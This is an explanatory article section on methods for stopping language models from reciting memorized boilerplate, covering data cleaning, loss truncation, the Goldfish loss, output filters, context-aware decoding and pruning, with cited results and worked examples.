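A website may repeat a line such as "Sign up for our Saturday newsletter" on every page. Cleaning software can count how many pages contain each line and delete lines that appear on more than a set number of pages. With a limit of 10, it would delete a newsletter line found on 400 pages but keep the news that a canal lock reopens on Tuesday. The method needs no minimum length, so it could catch short subtitle credits that deduplication misses. But it would also delete lines that belong on many pages, such as a safety warning on a medicine.

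No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of this step on recitation. The closest evidence from web text is that deleting repeated strings from C4 reduced recitation slightly more than deleting whole near-duplicate documents.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested a more selective rule for summaries and simplified texts. They deleted every sentence in a reference text that contained a name, number or date missing from the input, then fine-tuned BART on what remained. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported detail from 68.1% to 32.0%, and 285,160 of the 287,113 training examples remained. The rule would probably delete a helpline notice from a reference summary, because most articles don't contain the phone number.

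### Skipping examples with a high loss

Loss truncation is meant to find bad training examples automatically. It keeps a record of recent losses and ignores any example whose loss is above a cutoff, which can be set to exclude the highest 20%, for example. The method assumes that a reference summary is harder to predict if it contains details that the article lacks.

Flores and Cohan compared this method with their own deletion rule. They also tried a version that uses only the loss on names, numbers and similar details. The table shows the share of outputs that contained at least one such detail that was not in the input.

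| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Loss truncation based on details only | Unsupported sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

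Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but more than half of the news summaries still contained an unsupported detail. Before fine-tuning, reference texts with and without such details had about the same average loss. After one pass through the data, the texts with unsupported details had a slightly higher loss (0.134 against 0.112 for CNN and Daily Mail), but the two groups still overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them. Ordinary words far outnumber names and dates, so they largely determine the loss of the whole text.

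Looking only at details worked much better on Cochrane, but it lowered the summaries' ROUGE-L score from 44.7 with ordinary fine-tuning to 21.8. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order.

Loss truncation, which drops high-loss examples from training, is poorly suited to boilerplate. Some Cochrane summaries contain the template "The evidence is current to [date]", although the input doesn't give the date. The fine-tuned models reproduced the sentence with wrong dates. A template's fixed words soon have a low loss, so truncation would probably keep a notice with no blanks to fill in.

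### The Goldfish loss

Instead of skipping whole examples, a developer can leave individual tokens out of the loss. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, define the Goldfish loss as

loss = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the omitted tokens when it predicts later ones, but it gets no training in producing them.

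The software has to omit the same tokens from every copy of a passage, or the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. It therefore hashes the h tokens before each token to a number between 0 and 1, and omits the token if that number is below 1/k. The table applies this rule to the notice "Please keep your ticket until the end of the journey", with invented hash values, h = 2, k = 4 and each word treated as one token.

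| Two words before | Hash value | Next word | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please keep | 0.62 | your | Yes |
| keep your | 0.91 | ticket | Yes |
| your ticket | 0.13 | until | No |
| ticket until | 0.48 | the | Yes |
| until the | 0.77 | end | Yes |
| the end | 0.35 | of | Yes |
| end of | 0.08 | the | No |
| of the | 0.54 | journey | Yes |

After "Please keep your ticket", the model has to predict the next word from general patterns of English. If it writes "safe", the rest of the notice no longer fits. Omitting "the" after "end of" does little to prevent recitation, because almost any model would predict that word.

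Omitting tokens from the training loss protects long passages much more than short ones. Hans and colleagues calculate an example in which a model gives a probability of 0.999 to each trained token and 0.95 to each omitted token, with a third of the tokens omitted. The model would recite 256 tokens perfectly 1% of the time, compared with 77% under the ordinary loss. For 16 tokens, the figures are 75% and 98%.

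"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" describes a deliberately extreme test in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss (k = 4). The paper also tested smaller models trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia texts repeated 50 times each. With k = 3 or 4, these models' continuations were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never seen the texts.

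The method slows learning. With k = 4, a model needs a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. Hans and colleagues found no consistent loss on standard benchmarks, but a small h can stop a model from learning ordinary phrases. With h = 7, it might never learn to write "Power" at the end of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

The method also works when a model is trained further, though it can't erase what the model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it while training models with 70 and 405 billion parameters further on Wikipedia. Exact recall of the training text fell to about the same level as for text left out of that training. It still rose slightly in the larger model, which had probably memorized some of the omitted tokens earlier.

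### Apertus and the problem of near-duplicates

The largest test used Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained both models on 15 trillion tokens with a mild form of the Goldfish loss, which left 2% of tokens out of the loss and used h = 50. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times. After training, they prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original text.

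Recall stayed at the baseline no matter how often a passage had appeared. With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model's average ROUGE-L score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.178 for passages it had never seen and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times. Much of this output was repetitive, which could have lowered the scores by itself, so the team repeated the test with random sampling. This produced more varied text, and the scores were 0.175 and 0.180.

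The team didn't train a second Apertus with the ordinary loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the two losses in other models. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with the Goldfish loss, again omitting 2% of tokens, stayed below 0.4.

The method failed on texts that existed in several versions. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, the 22 that Apertus recalled best all came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear elsewhere in the training data, often with different line breaks. One extra line break changes the hash values for the next 50 tokens, so the software omits different tokens from each version, and the model can learn the complete text. Apertus also reproduced tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which the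 team thinks happened because it had learned their templates.

This weakness should be especially serious for boilerplate. Suppose the same 40-token newsletter notice appears below 1,000 different articles. The 50 tokens before any token in the notice include the end of the article, so the software omits different tokens on each page. On average, each token in the notice would still count on 980 pages, and the model could learn the whole notice. A template with a slot at least every 50 tokens has the same problem.

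With h = 13, the omitted tokens would be the same on every page from the notice's fourteenth token on. This would protect longer notices better but increase the risk of losing useful phrases. Nobody appears to have tested either setting on notices of this kind.

### Blocking known text

An operator who can't retrain a model can check its output as it is generated. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that checks every new run of ten tokens against a list taken from the training data. If the next token would complete a listed run, the filter sets that token's probability to zero, and the model chooses a different one.

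The list is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. Storing every ten-token run from the 800-gigabyte Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only repeated runs, which a model is most likely to have memorized, reduced that to 1.6 gigabytes.

The filter blocks exact copies but lets near-copies through. Suppose a model is reciting a 30-token notice. The filter blocks the tenth token, and the model substitutes another. The remaining words still match the notice closely enough for the model to continue reciting it, and the filter blocks only two more tokens, the twentieth and thirtieth. The result shares 27 of 30 tokens with the original. For a misplaced helpline notice, this could be worse than doing nothing, because an altered token might be a digit in the phone number.

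In tests on GPT-Neo, the filter made continuations less similar to the originals at every model size, but the average BLEU score was still around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ippolito and colleagues found a similar problem in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. When they prompted it with a common software licence, it continued the text with changes such as "redistribut" and "AS published", and the option didn't block it.

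The ten-token limit doesn't block notices shorter than that, including many subtitle credits. A lower limit would block more of them, but also more ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues report no loss of general performance with their settings, but a user who asks for the exact text of a licence would get an altered copy.

### Boosting what the input adds

Comparing a passage's probability with and without the input can reveal recitation, and the same comparison can guide the choice of each new token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding. It gives each possible next token y the score

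log p(y | x) + a[log p(y | x) − log p(y)]

where x is the input and a sets the strength of the adjustment. Both probabilities also depend on the words already written. To get p(y), the software runs the model again without the input. In a 2025 test, *PrefixNLI* (2025) kept the instruction to summarize and replaced the document with "[Text omitted]".

Suppose a model has written two sentences about repairs to a canal lock. With a = 0.5, raising e to the power of the score gives a token a weight of p(y | x) × √(p(y | x)/p(y)). Dividing each weight by their total gives the new probabilities:

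| Next token | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For", which begins a helpline notice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37% |
| "Engineers", which begins a sentence about the repairs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 59% |
| End of the summary | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4% |

Greedy decoding would have started the notice, but with the adjustment the model continues with the repairs. The adjustment also makes the model less likely to end the summary, which would be unhelpful if it had nothing left to report.

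The method can make recitation more likely if the article itself triggers the notice. If "For" had a probability of only 0.125 without the article, its weight would be 0.50 × √4, or 1.0, which is higher than the weight of "Engineers". The method also has little effect once a notice has begun, because the remaining words hardly depend on the article.

Shi and colleagues tested the method directly on memorized proverbs. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and begins "Better late than". The second run of the model sees only the beginning of the proverb. With a = 1, the models gave the requested ending more often:

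| Model | Requested ending, ordinary decoding | Requested ending, input boosted |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The improvement is large, but both LLaMA models still failed on more than 40% of the proverbs. On one set of ordinary questions, the method lowered FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. That model had been trained on the same set, so remembering the answers helped.

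Results for summaries also depend on the model. *Characterizing Context Influence and Hallucination in Summarization* (Flemings, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with the equivalent of a = 0.5. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, an automatic measure of how well the article supports the summary rose from 58.5 to 71.9 for LLaMA 3 8B. It rose less, from 75.8 to 80.0, for the version trained to follow instructions, which already relied more on the input. When the models answered medical questions from research abstracts, support also improved, but both LLaMA 3 models' ROUGE-L scores fell slightly.

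The main side effect was copying from the input. In one example, LLaMA 3 repeated a long sentence about Japan's air force and UFOs word for word, while ordinary decoding paraphrased the article. Flemings and colleagues mainly worry about privacy, since an input may contain personal details. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly doubles the computation, because the model runs twice for each token.

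General scores like these are a weak guide to recitation. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries, of which 83 came from misreading the input and 17 introduced an outside fact. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those 17. A method can therefore improve the scores without reducing recitation much, or prevent many recitations with little effect on the scores.

### Pruning

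Operators often prune a model, removing some of its weights to make it cheaper to run. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that pruning can also reduce unsupported content. They removed half of the weights from two models. Readers then compared the original and pruned models' summaries of 100 news articles, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often readers judged each version to be worse; in the remaining cases, they chose neither.

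| Problem | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unsupported content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of what a model has memorized, making it rely more on the article it is summarizing. The summaries shared more wording with the articles as more weights were removed, but that could also mean the weakened models had become worse at paraphrasing. Pruning raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.5 to 10.8. The study didn't test recitation, and for Mistral the difference in unsupported content was too small to mean much.

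### What users can do

A user can let the model stop on its own, since a forced minimum length probably caused the helpline notices in the BART summaries. Asking for a shorter text may also help. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that unsupported content in long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B is concentrated towards the end. A comparison with human-written summaries suggested that the task can't fully explain this. One possible cause is that the model attends more to its own words as the summary grows. If so, the problem resembles a recitation that keeps itself going, but the study measured all unsupported content, not just recitation.

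Users of a translation system can try putting an exclamation mark before the source, as Raunak and Menezes did.

Pointing out an unusual detail in an altered riddle, such as the day the cowboy leaves, seems an obvious way to prevent a stock answer, but apparently no one has published a test of this. The proverb experiment comes closest, because its prompt states the unusual ending outright. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA 13B followed that instruction 23.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B. The models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that explicit instructions help much more with models trained to follow them.

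*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) tested more detailed instructions and prompts that repeated one or two sentences of the input. Six models summarized eight biotechnology abstracts with seven versions of the prompt, producing 336 summaries. The researchers scored the summaries by their similarity to the abstracts. Copying from the abstract raises these scores, and one short sentence of boilerplate would barely lower them, so they are a poor test of whether a prompt prevents recitation.

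### How to judge a remedy

A remedy should prevent recited errors without removing standard wording that belongs in the output. *SoK*, a survey of memorization (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), lists the ability to quote as one benefit of memorizing exact text, and lists ignoring instructions as one harm.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests. In 100 of them the model adds a misplaced notice, and in another 500 the user needs standard wording. A strict filter prevents 80 of the misplaced notices but spoils 150 correct answers. A milder one prevents 50 and spoils 10. If a misplaced notice does c times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the strict filter is better than no filter only if 80c is greater than 150, which means c is above about 1.9. It is better than the milder filter only if 30c is greater than 140, which means c is above about 4.7.

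To make this calculation, researchers need to test inputs where the standard wording is wrong and inputs where it is right. Zolkepli did this for Whisper, using recordings with no voice for the first and spoken stock phrases for the second. The studies of the Goldfish loss, output blocking and context-aware decoding measured general abilities instead. A model could lose the ability to quote a licence correctly and still do equally well on those tests.
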